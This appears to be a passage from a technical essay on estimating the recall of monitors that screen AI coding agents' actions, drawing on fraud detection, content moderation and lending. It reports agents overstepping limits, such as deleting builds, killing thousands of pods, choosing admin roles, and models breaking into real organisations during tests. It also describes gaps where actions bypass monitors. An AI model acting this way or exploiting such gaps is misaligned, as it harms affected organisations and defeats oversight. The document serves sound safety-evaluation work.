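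The rule requires the violation rates, which the audit is meant to estimate. Wei and colleagues first make a rough estimate from a small pilot sample of each group. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary non-violation to each pilot, so that a group with no violations in its pilot still gets some audits. In a test on six Reddit forums, where 1.5% to 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, dividing the sample in this way reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. Violations by agents may be much rarer. A pilot of 50 from the 90,000 low-scoring actions would almost certainly contain none, so earlier audits are probably a better guide to the rates.

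A score that ranks actions badly makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because reviewers supply the labels and the weights correct for the uneven selection. Reviewers' mistakes do bias it, so a second person has to check every violation the audit reports.

Even the best of these plans leaves the recall uncertain. One standard error either side of 80 misses is a range of 35 to 125, which puts the recall between 49% and 77%. Pooling ten similar periods would narrow this to between 56% and 65%, if the agents and the monitor had not changed over those periods. With a uniform draw, an operator would have to read about 53,000 of the 98,000 actions to be 95% sure of estimating the number of misses to within 20%.

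This audit covers the monitor's misses. The consequences of the 200 blocked actions never occurred, so those actions require a different method, such as releasing a few low-risk ones at random.

### When an audit finds nothing

If reviewers find no violations, the formula gives zero misses and a recall of 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study in which this happened. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because those examinations found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

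An upper bound is more informative. If a share p of the unflagged actions are violations, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the operator audits 2,000 unflagged actions chosen uniformly at random and finds no violations, it can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate among unflagged actions is below 0.15%. At that bound, 98,000 unflagged actions would include at most 147 missed violations. If the monitor flagged 120 violations, its recall is therefore at least 120/267, or about 45%.

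The bound is much weaker if most of the audits were near the threshold. In the 1,600/400 plan, even if the 400 audits of low-scoring actions found no violations, there could still be about 675 among the other 90,000.

### How content platforms measure what they missed

Facebook has published estimates of this kind for years. Of the hate speech it removed in 2021, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this "proactive rate" did not show what the company was missing, and called prevalence its most important metric. Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of violating content. Facebook (2019) compares it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples the content that people saw and labels the violations. YouTube also has reviewers check a sample of views to estimate its "violative view rate",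 which is described in Google's *Transparency Report*.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026. The figure had been 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier, and Meta attributes the rise to world events.

A change in labelling can also move the figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a rise in the same category that followed better training in how to label violations. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta plans another change of method, using AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. An operator who changes reviewers or review criteria should label some actions both the old way and the new way, so that nobody mistakes a new standard for a change in the agents.

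The equivalent figure for agents is the share of permitted actions that are violations. In the running example, that is 140 of 99,800, or 0.14%. Platforms count views because a post does more harm when more people see it. An operator could similarly report a second figure that weights each action by its severity.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses its moderation models to find violations faster without letting them decide the result. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of its work. If C is an item's number of views, y is 1 for a violation,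 and p is its probability of being drawn, then

estimated prevalence = sum of (C × y/p) / sum of (C/p)

With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. When a risk model gets worse, the confidence interval widens but the estimate should stay correct on average. Before Pinterest adopts a new risk model for sampling, it computes the prevalence with both the old and new models and checks that the results agree.

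Dobi and colleagues also report an "effective sample size", which falls as the weights become more uneven. It equals (sum of a)² / (sum of a²), where a is an item's weight in the estimate. For the agent audit, the 1,600/400 division has an effective size of only about 470, because 400 low-scoring actions represent 90,000. The 680/1,320 division has an effective size of about 1,540. This is lower than the 2,000 of a uniform draw, even though the division gives a more precise estimate of the misses. A low effective size is therefore a reason to check the weights, but it does not prove that the sample is bad.

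Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of the three policy areas. Few operators of coding agents could label that many with human reviewers, but a model could do most of the labelling if people checked every violation it reported.

### Staff reports

Random audits are expensive, so operators look for cheaper evidence. One kind is the overlap between the monitor's flags and incidents that employees report on their own. If the reports are independent of the flags, then

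estimated recall = reported incidents that the monitor flagged / all reported incidents

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population in much the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The method fails if some fish are easier to catch both times.

Incidents vary in the same way, since a deleted database is obvious to both the monitor and the staff. Suppose half of the 200 violations in the running example are obvious and half are subtle.

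| | Violations | Flagged by the monitor | Reported by staff | Reported and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 95 | 20 | 19 |
| Subtle | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 20 | 19 |

The overlap gives an estimated recall of 19/20, or 95%, but the true figure is 60%. The estimate would also be too high if employees reported incidents because they had seen the monitor's alerts.

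OpenAI's statement that its monitor flagged every incident employees had reported is evidence of this type. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at Pinterest, which gives some reason for caution. Staff reports are more useful when they identify a violation the monitor did not flag, because even one proves that the monitor missed something and gives engineers an example to study.

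### Planted test cases

An operator can also plant violations and count how many the monitor flags. The operator knows how many violations were planted, and the method works even for attacks so rare that no audit would find one. If 2,000 random audits of 10 million trajectories found no sabotage, the upper bound would be 15,000 cases.

Planted cases may not resemble real ones. In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic data thefts but 17% of real dangerous actions from its incident log. The gap shows how much measured recall can depend on the choice of test. The two sets also contained different kinds of action, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from using synthetic cases.

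Planted tests are more informative if the operator reports the results separately for each type of violation. Dividing the number of flagged violations of a type by the monitor's recall on planted cases of that type gives an estimate of the total for that type. In the example above, the monitor flagged 95 conspicuous and 25 subtle violations. If its recall on planted cases was 95% and 25% respectively, the estimated total is 95/0.95 + 25/0.25 = 200, which is correct. If the planted subtle cases were too easy and the monitor caught half of them, the estimate would fall to 150, and the monitor's overall recall would appear to be 80%. The operator cannot correct for a type of violation that nobody planted.

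GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examined monitors that read transcripts after agents have acted. Its 2026 paper, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well these monitors work from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. GovAI argues that the overlap between OpenAI's monitoring and staff reports means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

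The missing stages could greatly reduce the share of attacks caught. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks that reach them, the whole system catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks companies to report the share of agents' outputs that the monitors cover and the time from attack to detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble plausible real ones.

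These recommendations would make the published figures much easier to interpret. They do not include a random audit of unflagged transcripts, which would be a poor way to look for rare sabotage. An audit is the better method for more common violations, such as deleting a colleague's files on a vague instruction, because it samples what agents actually do.

### Actions the monitor never receives

An audit that samples from the monitor's own log misses every action that bypassed the monitor. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, actions that match a user's narrow permission rules run without the monitor scoring them. Users can also switch the checks off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions.

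Suppose that the organisation's agents took another 20,000 actions that the monitor did not cover, and that 0.5% of them were violations. Those 100 violations would lower the share that the monitor flagged from 60% (120 of 200) to 40% (120 of 300), and no audit of the original 98,000 actions would reveal the difference.

The operator should therefore draw the sample from a record of everything the agents ran, such as the operating system's log of commands, and audit actions without a score as a separate group. Even this record omits agents that people run on personal laptops or unregistered accounts. The operator can find those by checking access keys, network traffic and bills from model providers.

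## Learning from actions that were blocked

Permitted actions alone give a misleading picture of what is dangerous, because the monitor has already blocked the clearest violations. Suppose agents propose 100 deletions of remote branches, of which 40 are violations, and the monitor blocks 38 of the violations and 2 of the legitimate deletions. Only 2 of the 60 deletions that run are violations, or about 3%, compared with 40% of the proposals. A new monitor trained only on the permitted deletions could learn that deleting remote branches is nearly always fine, and let through most of what the old monitor blocked.

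### Stripe's random release

Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, had this problem with card fraud. Stripe's engineers trained a model on payments from January to September, tested it on October's payments, and began blocking every payment that scored above 50 out of 100. A year later they repeated the process with the same features and algorithm. The new model did much worse on its test data, and then did badly in production.

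The old model had been blocking payments for a year, and cardholders don't dispute payments that Stripe has blocked, so the new training data lacked most of the fraud that the old model was good at catching. In the abstract of an earlier version of the talk, Manapat adds that a model trained on such data will be biased towards detecting the kinds of fraud its predecessor let through. A popular explanation for the drop was that fraudsters had adapted. Manapat agrees that they adapt but doesn't think this could account for such a large drop.

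Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments. Of these, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the model's precision is 80%. Each released payment stands for 20, which means the model caught an estimated 80,000 frauds:

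recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

Without the weights, an analyst would count 4,000 frauds above the threshold and 10,000 below it, and would estimate recall at 29%. Training the next model requires the same weights, so each released payment counts 20 times.

Releasing a flat 5% of payments, whatever their score, loses too much money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore made the chance of release fall as the score rises. It releases relatively many payments that score 51, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. Manapat compares this to a risk team that deliberately accepts $10,000 a month in fraud losses and wants to spend the money where the model is least certain.

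For each payment, Stripe logs the score, its probability of being allowed, what the model alone would have done, and what Stripe actually did. Manapat gives a small example with four payments that went through, each weighted by the inverse of its probability of being allowed, as in a random audit.

| Payment | Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
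| B | 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Yes |
| D | Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |

Another payment scored 55 and had a 0.30 chance of release, but it was not selected in the draw. It stayed blocked, so it has no outcome and is excluded from the calculation.

To evaluate the rule "block above 50", an analyst adds up the weights of the payments it would block. These are C and D, with a total weight of 5 + 4 = 9. Only C is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. The two fraudulent payments, B and C, have a total weight of 1 + 5 = 6. The rule catches only C, so recall is 5/6, or 83%.

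The same four rows can evaluate rules that Stripe has never used:

| Rule | Weight blocked | Fraud in that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block above 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| Block above 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| Block above 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Engineers can compare any number of new models in this way by scoring the logged payments with each one. An ordinary A/B test, which gives each model a share of the live traffic, needs a new trial for every candidate.

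### When one payment outweighs a thousand

A threshold of 62 looks better than 50 in the table, with the same recall and perfect precision. But the whole difference comes from payment D. The effective sample size shows how little data there is:

(1 + 1 + 5 + 4)² / (1² + 1² + 5² + 4²) = 121 / 43 = 2.8

More data may not help if some of the weights are very large. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates fluctuated because the release curve was steep. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of release gets a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

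Suppose Stripe has released 1,000 payments with a weight of 20 each, and 800 of them were fraudulent. The estimated precision is 80% and the effective sample size is 1,000. Stripe then releases one payment with a weight of 10,000. The estimate rises to 87% if that payment is fraudulent and falls to 53% if it's genuine. Either way, the effective sample size drops to 9.

If Stripe had kept every payment's chance of release at 1% or higher, the extra payment would have a weight of 100. The effective sample size would be about 985, and a genuine payment would lower the estimate only from 80% to 79.6%. But Stripe would have had to release 100 times as many of the payments it was most sure were fraudulent. Capping the weights afterward lets through no additional fraud, but it biases the estimate because the capped payments no longer represent all the similar blocked payments.

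Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by bootstrapping. An analyst draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one, then recalculates precision and recall. The analyst repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the spread of the results approximates the margin of error. This works poorly when heavy payments are so rare that the original table contains none, because redrawing its rows cannot add any.

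The calculation also assumes that the rows are independent. Manapat doubts that this is true of payments, because a fraudster whose card is declined tries again. He recommends treating a whole checkout session as one event and either releasing or blocking every attempt in it.

Agents also retry blocked actions, which raises the chance that one is released. If an agent attempts the same deletion three times and each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one goes through is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If the operator gives the deletion a weight of 20 (1/0.05), it will count nearly three times as much as it should, since the right weight is about 7 (1/0.14). The operator can avoid this by making one random draw per task and applying it to every attempt at the same goal.

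### Whether agents' blocked actions should be released

Releasing a fraudulent transaction costs a known sum of money. Some blocked agent actions would do similarly limited harm if released, such as installing a package in a container that the operator will throw away, or cancelling a job that anyone can restart. Others could do much more. In its August article, Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. No improvement in a monitor would justify releasing any of these at random.

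Stripe's release curve would not reliably exclude damaging actions, because it depends on a score that measures how likely an action is to be a violation, not how much damage it would do. A deletion in a production database might score just above the threshold, where the curve releases the most. An operator of agents should first use fixed rules about the target and its backup to decide which actions are eligible for release, then apply a curve to those. If the agents work for customers, the customers should agree to random releases beforehand, since they would bear the loss. Random release also means that an attacker who can make an agent retry gets another chance with each attempt.

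Outcome data provide no information about actions that have no chance of being released. Auto mode has a class of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation and which the classifier is designed never to approve. Released actions cannot represent this class, however long the operator collects data. Any precision computed from releases describes only the actions that could have been released, which may well differ from the rest in how often they are violations.

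Even for eligible actions, releasing a small share yields little data. The second check in the running example blocked 200 actions, 60 of them violations. If all 200 were eligible, a 5% release would let about 10 run, including 3 violations. An estimate of total violations based on those 10 would have a standard deviation of 34, when the true number is 60. OpenAI's snapshot had only 7 denials in 10,000 actions, so a 5% release would let through about one denied action for every 29,000 actions.

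The operator would also learn less from the release than Stripe did. Stripe needed the outcome because a payment record doesn't show whether the cardholder made the payment. Whether an agent's action was a violation depends on what a careful reviewer could have known beforehand, so someone would still have to judge the action after its release, and in most cases they could have judged it while it was blocked.

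### Judging an action that never ran

The most direct alternative is to have reviewers read the transcript of every blocked action. In the running example, this would take 200 reviews and involve no sampling error. Anthropic's test set of real dangerous actions already includes some that never ran.

The user's messages also help reviewers judge whether a block was correct. A version of Anthropic's classifier that was given only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. Mixing blocked and permitted actions in one queue, with the verdicts hidden, keeps the block from influencing reviewers.

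A block rate cannot replace these reviews because it doesn't distinguish correct denials from false alarms. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure shows only that the classifier is active.

When a transcript doesn't show what a blocked command would have done, running the command in an isolated copy of the system can show it, as it did for Wu and colleagues with `make clean`. The copy has to match the system as it was when the monitor blocked the action, so the operator must save that state or run the test immediately. Copying a large database is expensive and may expose personal data to more people. Commands that use outside services are harder to test, because the operator can't make a private copy of a customer's inbox or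 a supplier's payment system, and a fake version may respond differently. The test also shows only a command's effects, so it would confirm that the command in record 88214 deletes nine folders, but not whether the release team had agreed.

The user can often say whether they consented to an action, but a prompt to approve or refuse is a poor way to ask, because users approve nearly everything. A specific question, such as "Did you want the branches on the server deleted too, or only those on your own machine?", would probably get a better answer. Agents also don't always ask. After more than half of the denials in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer way to continue, so an operator who learned only from users' answers would have no labels for those denials.

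An operator can test whether the monitor should block more by logging which actions a stricter threshold would have stopped, while letting them run as before. This adds no risk compared with the current policy, and reviewers can see what the actions led to. In the earlier example, 8,000 unflagged actions scored just below the flagging threshold and contained 60 of the 80 misses. The log would show that a lower threshold added 8,000 flags, and an audit of a sample would show that about 1 in 133 of those flags was correct.

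The test cannot show how the agent would have responded to a block. If an agent repeats a mistaken command fifty times, the log will show fifty would-be blocks, though a real block might have made it change course after the first. The test also doesn't help with loosening the monitor, because the current threshold blocks the actions that a higher one would newly permit. To learn about those actions, the operator still has to use transcripts, copies or releases.

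### Appeals and overrides

When a platform removes a post, its author can appeal, and a successful appeal seems to provide a ready-made label for a false alarm. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up what the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) gives figures for one dispute body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe.

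| Who decided the appeal | Period | Appeals | Overturned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Dispute bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Dispute bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% | Maynard |
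| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 | 74% | EconoTimes |

These percentages don't measure how often moderation decisions were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. If 30% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 300 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, it will reverse 62.5% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all its removals were mistakes.

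The true gap between the two groups is unknown, and it surely varies. Among the services Maynard lists, YouTube reversed 9.6% of its decisions on appeal, TikTok 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%. The services differ in their rules, users and definitions of a complaint, so these figures can't be used to rank how accurately they moderate. Platforms also discourage some appeals. They suspended users 1.65 million times for plainly unfounded complaints, and 1.5 million of those suspensions were on YouTube.

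Only about one dispute reached an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all eleven certified bodies are currently free for users and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. If the bodies began to charge users, people with weak cases might stop appealing, and the overturn rate could rise without any change in moderation.

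Some decisions are overturned on procedural grounds, without a judgement about the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the Centre ruled for the user because the platform did not supply the content. Such cases may help explain the 85.5%. EconoTimes' 74% excludes them, but it combines disputes about removals with disputes about content that platforms had left up. In the second group, an overturned decision is a miss, not a false alarm. An engineer who used appeals as labels would have to separate these three kinds of case.

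For coding agents, the closest equivalent to an appeal is a user overriding a block. In Codex, a user can open a list of up to 10 recent denials and approve one, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The approval covers one retry of that exact action. Auto-review then checks the retry with the override as context, and can still block it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

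A block can be correct even if the user later overrides it. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR", the monitor blocks a force-push, and the user then approves it, giving a permission that was missing before. The monitor should learn to block the force-push when it has only the vague request, and to allow it once the user has specifically approved it. The record should therefore keep the original attempt and the retry as two entries, each with the context the monitor had at the time. If an engineer relabels the first attempt as a false alarm, the monitor will learn that vague requests are enough authorization, which is the error Anthropic found behind most of the cleared violations it examined.

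The blocks that users override are also unrepresentative of all blocks. Users have little reason to override a block that the agent worked around, and may never notice it. They more often override blocks that hold up urgent work, whether or not those blocks were correct. Overrides are still useful because each one identifies a block that a user disagreed with, and a reviewer can then decide whether it was correct. To estimate how often blocks are mistaken, the operator needs a random sample of all blocks, including those that nobody contested.

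### Guessing outcomes, as lenders do

Lenders have the same gap in their data. They learn which borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, as *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) explains. "Reject inference" is the practice of guessing those missing outcomes and adding them to the training data.

The simplest way to infer outcomes for rejected loan applicants adds no new information. A lender fits a model to its borrowers and finds that people with a certain income and credit history default 5% of the time. It assumes that rejected applicants with the same profile would have defaulted at the same rate, adds them to the data on that assumption, and refits the model. The estimate for that profile is still 5%, because the new labels came from the old model, although the dataset is now larger and looks more convincing.

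Other versions give more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. This can correct a model that is too simple to fit every group well, but selective labels still limit it, because loan officers reject people for reasons they don't record, and a strict cut-off leaves no borrowers beyond it to reweight. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, also warn against ignoring the rejected applicants, because testing a model on a different population from the one it will serve can be highly misleading.

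A lender can also assume that rejected applicants default at, for example, twice the rate of similar borrowers. This does change the model, but the change comes entirely from that assumed rate. Chen and Astebro (2017) criticise common methods as ad hoc and for adding untested assumptions. They argue for treating the problem as one of missing data, which requires a lender to state why the outcomes are missing.

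In the running example, such a guess can greatly change the estate of the monitor's recall. Suppose the operator knows of the 60 violations among the cleared flags and the 80 that the monitor missed, but has no labels for the 200 blocked actions. If none of the 200 was a violation, recall is 60/140, or 43%. If all of them were, it is 260/340, or 76%. If the blocked actions had the same violation rate as the cleared ones, 3.3%, it would be about 46%. The true figure is 60%, which the operator can find by having reviewers read the 200 transcripts.

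One source of real evidence for lenders is how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Chen and Astebro mention it, along with concerns about its legality, quality and cost. The equivalent for agents is what happens when a user runs the blocked command by hand, which Anthropic allows even for hard denies. If the operator logs the user's own commands and can match them to the block, it learns the outcome without releasing any blocked actions itself. Users will run only the commands they want, so these outcomes can't represent all blocked actions, but they may be the only ones available for actions that no operator would release at random.

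## Working with labels that arrive late

The release team reported its builds missing about 19 hours after the agent deleted them. An engineer who retrained the monitor on the evening of the deletion would have found a flag and a clearance in record 88214 but no report of missing builds, and might have counted it as a false alarm.

Label delay is the time between an action and the arrival of its label. A reviewer's verdict is a fast label, usually arriving within minutes or days, because the reviewer can read the transcript as soon as the action has run. A slow label depends on somebody discovering a problem, for instance when a cardholder disputes a payment, a team reports an incident, or a developer traces a fault to a change an agent made weeks before. Somebody then has to judge whether the action was a violation, which adds to the delay.

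An action that nobody has complained about yet is unlabelled. It may well be safe, but it may also have caused damage that nobody has noticed, or that people noticed without knowing an agent was responsible.

### How long the evidence takes

The best measurements of label delay come from card fraud. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long after the first fraud a card was blocked in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. A large majority were blocked within a week to ten days, but cardholders sometimes reported frauds weeks later.

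Nguyen and colleagues also used the transactions that arrive during the wait for a label. More than 90% of the cards had at least one more transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, a model given the next few transactions on a card as well as the earlier ones detected fraud better than one given only the earlier ones. An agent's later commands could help in the same way. If an agent deletes a folder and then starts searching for a backup, a reviewer should probably look at the deletion even if nobody has complained. The live monitor can't use this evidence because it scores the deletion before the agent issues the later commands.

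Nobody seems to have published a comparable delay curve for AI agents, only individual cases whose delays vary widely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets. In three incidents, a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, roughly three months later. It started the review only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

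In one of these incidents, a model published a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic identified the incident only in its July review. Evidence of the violation existed almost immediately but did not reach the people who could have connected it to the transcript.

The delay was much shorter at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The first of these actions was therefore about three days old when AISI found out.

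Two delays, one of three days and one of three months, are too few to estimate a distribution, and incidents that nobody discovered have no delay to measure. An operator has to estimate the distribution from the timestamps in its own records.

### Why the newest data look safest

Suppose 30% of agents' violations surface within a day, as with compromised cards. The 1,800 cleared flags in the running example include 60 violations, of which only 18 would be known after one day. An analyst who counted all the other actions as safe would report a violation rate of 1.0% instead of the true 3.3%.

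The table below shows five batches of 1,800 cleared flags, each with 60 violations. The 30% share comes from the card data, and the other shares are invented.

| Age of batch | Share of violations surfaced | Violations known | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30% | 18 | 1.0% |
| 3 days | 55% | 33 | 1.8% |
| 7 days | 80% | 48 | 2.7% |
| 14 days | 90% | 54 | 3.0% |
| 30 days | 100% | 60 | 3.3% |

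The violation rate would seem to fall by more than two-thirds in a month on a chart by date, although the actual rate had not changed. A team that had just updated its monitor could easily attribute the drop to the update.

To correct for this, an analyst divides by the share of violations expected to have surfaced by that age:

estimated violations = violations known so far / share expected to have surfaced

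For the newest batch, this gives an estimated 18/0.30 = 60 violations. To combine batches of different ages, the analyst can divide the total number of known violations by the sum of each batch's size times its surfaced share. Here the result is 213/6,390, or 3.3%. This method gives older batches more influence, which is sensible because their labels are more complete.

The correction makes estimates for very young batches noisy. After one day, chance in which violations surface first is alone enough to give the estimate a standard deviation of about 12 around the true 60. After one hour, when 1% have surfaced, each known violation counts as 100, and there is a 55% chance that none is known.

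The delay curve has to come from old batches. In a batch only seven days old, 18 of the 48 known violations surfaced on the first day, which suggests a first-day share of 37.5%. Dividing 18 by that share would give 48 violations instead of 60, because the slowest cases are missing from both the curve and the count.

Insurers have the same problem with accidents that policyholders have not yet reported, and they estimate the curve in steps. An operator can do the same. In batches at least seven days old, 37.5% of the violations known by day 7 were known by day 1. In batches at least 30 days old, 80% of the violations known by day 30 were known by day 7. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 30% of the violations known by day 30 were known by day 1 (0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30). The operator can therefore use recent batches for the early part of the curve and needs old ones only for the late part.

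### When the correction fails

The curve describes only violations that eventually surface. If 20 of the 60 violations never surfaced, the first day would reveal 30% of the other 40, which is 12, and the estimate would be 12/0.30 = 40. Waiting longer would not reveal the missing 20, but a random audit of old actions could, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

The estimate is also wrong if people start reporting problems faster or more slowly. During a holiday, perhaps people report only 15% of violations within a day. The operator would then know of 9 and estimate 30, half the true number.

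A change in the kind of violation is harder to notice. Suppose half of the 60 violations are conspicuous and half are subtle, and that 50% of the conspicuous ones but only 10% of the subtle ones surface within a day. Then 15 + 3 = 18 surface within a day, as before. A new version of the agent then causes 10 conspicuous violations and 50 subtle ones. Only 5 + 5 = 10 surface within a day, and dividing by 0.30 gives an estimate of 33, so violations seem to have fallen by almost half when there are still 60. A separate curve for each type would give the right answer, 5/0.50 + 5/0.10 = 60, but an operator needs many old violations of each type to estimate those curves.

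Violations can also surface all at once. Anthropic's three incidents were found within two days because somebody searched the transcripts, and no curve drawn beforehand would have predicted that. An operator should keep violations found by such a search separate from those that surface without one.

Like the correction for reviewer error, this one fixes only the rate, even when it works. It implies that about 42 of the 1,782 cleared flags without a complaint are violations, but it doesn't identify them. If an engineer marked all 1,782 actions "safe" and trained a monitor on the one-day-old batch, 70% of the batch's violations would have the wrong label. After a seven-day wait, 20% would still be mislabeled. Waiting longer gives better labels, but the data become less relevant as agents and their tasks change.

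### Separate models for fast and slow labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues developed a way to use recent labels along with older, more complete ones. They tested it on more than 75 million online card payments from two periods between September 2013 and May 2015, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. In their experiments, investigators check the 100 riskiest cards each day and label the recent payments on them. Labels for all other payments arrive seven days after the payment.

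The method trains two classifiers and updates them daily. One is trained only on the past 15 days of investigators' feedback, and the other on all payments made 7 to 14 days ago, whose labels are now available. Each classifier estimates the probability that a new payment is fraudulent, and the system ranks the payments by the average of the two estimates.

The obvious alternative is to train one classifier on both the feedback and the older labels. The table shows the average number of fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day with each approach.

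| What the system learned from | 2013 data | 2014–15 data |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and older labels, two classifiers averaged | 35 | 37 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| Every label from the past week, as if known at once | 25 | 30 |
| Feedback and older labels, pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Older labels only | 21 | 25 |

Separating the two kinds of label let the investigators find 12 or 13 more fraudulent cards a day than pooling them did. Pooling was barely better than ignoring the feedback.

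One reason is that the older labels far outnumber the feedback. The larger dataset contains about 185,000 payments a day, so eight days of older labels cover nearly 1.5 million payments, while the feedback comes from only 100 cards a day. In an earlier paper on the method, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues point out that feedback therefore has little influence on a pooled classifier.

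A second experiment mainly varied how much influence the feedback had. It used eight classifiers each trained on one day of older labels, and a ninth trained on feedback. In the 2014–15 data, the system found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 checked when all nine had an equal vote, and 39 when the feedback classifier had half of the total vote.

Investigators also see only payments that already look suspicious, so the labels in their feedback help a classifier separate fraud from genuine payments that resemble it. This may explain the third row of the table. A classifier with every label from the past week had fresher and far more complete data than any bank could get, but it found fewer fraudulent cards than the one trained on feedback alone.

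The method doesn't seem to need much tuning. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used hindsight to choose the best weighting of the two classifiers for each day. The best weight for the feedback classifier averaged 0.52, and choosing weights this way gained little over a fixed 0.5. When they lengthened the label delay to 15 days and used 30 days of feedback, the averaged system still found 38 fraudulent cards per 100 in both datasets, compared with 25 for pooling.

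They also tried a standard remedy for a biased sample, reweighting the feedback to resemble ordinary payments. This lowered the feedback classifier's result from 32 to 26 in the 2014–15 data, because the riskiest payments received the least weight. Weights that correct an estimated violation rate can therefore hurt a model used to rank the most suspicious cases.

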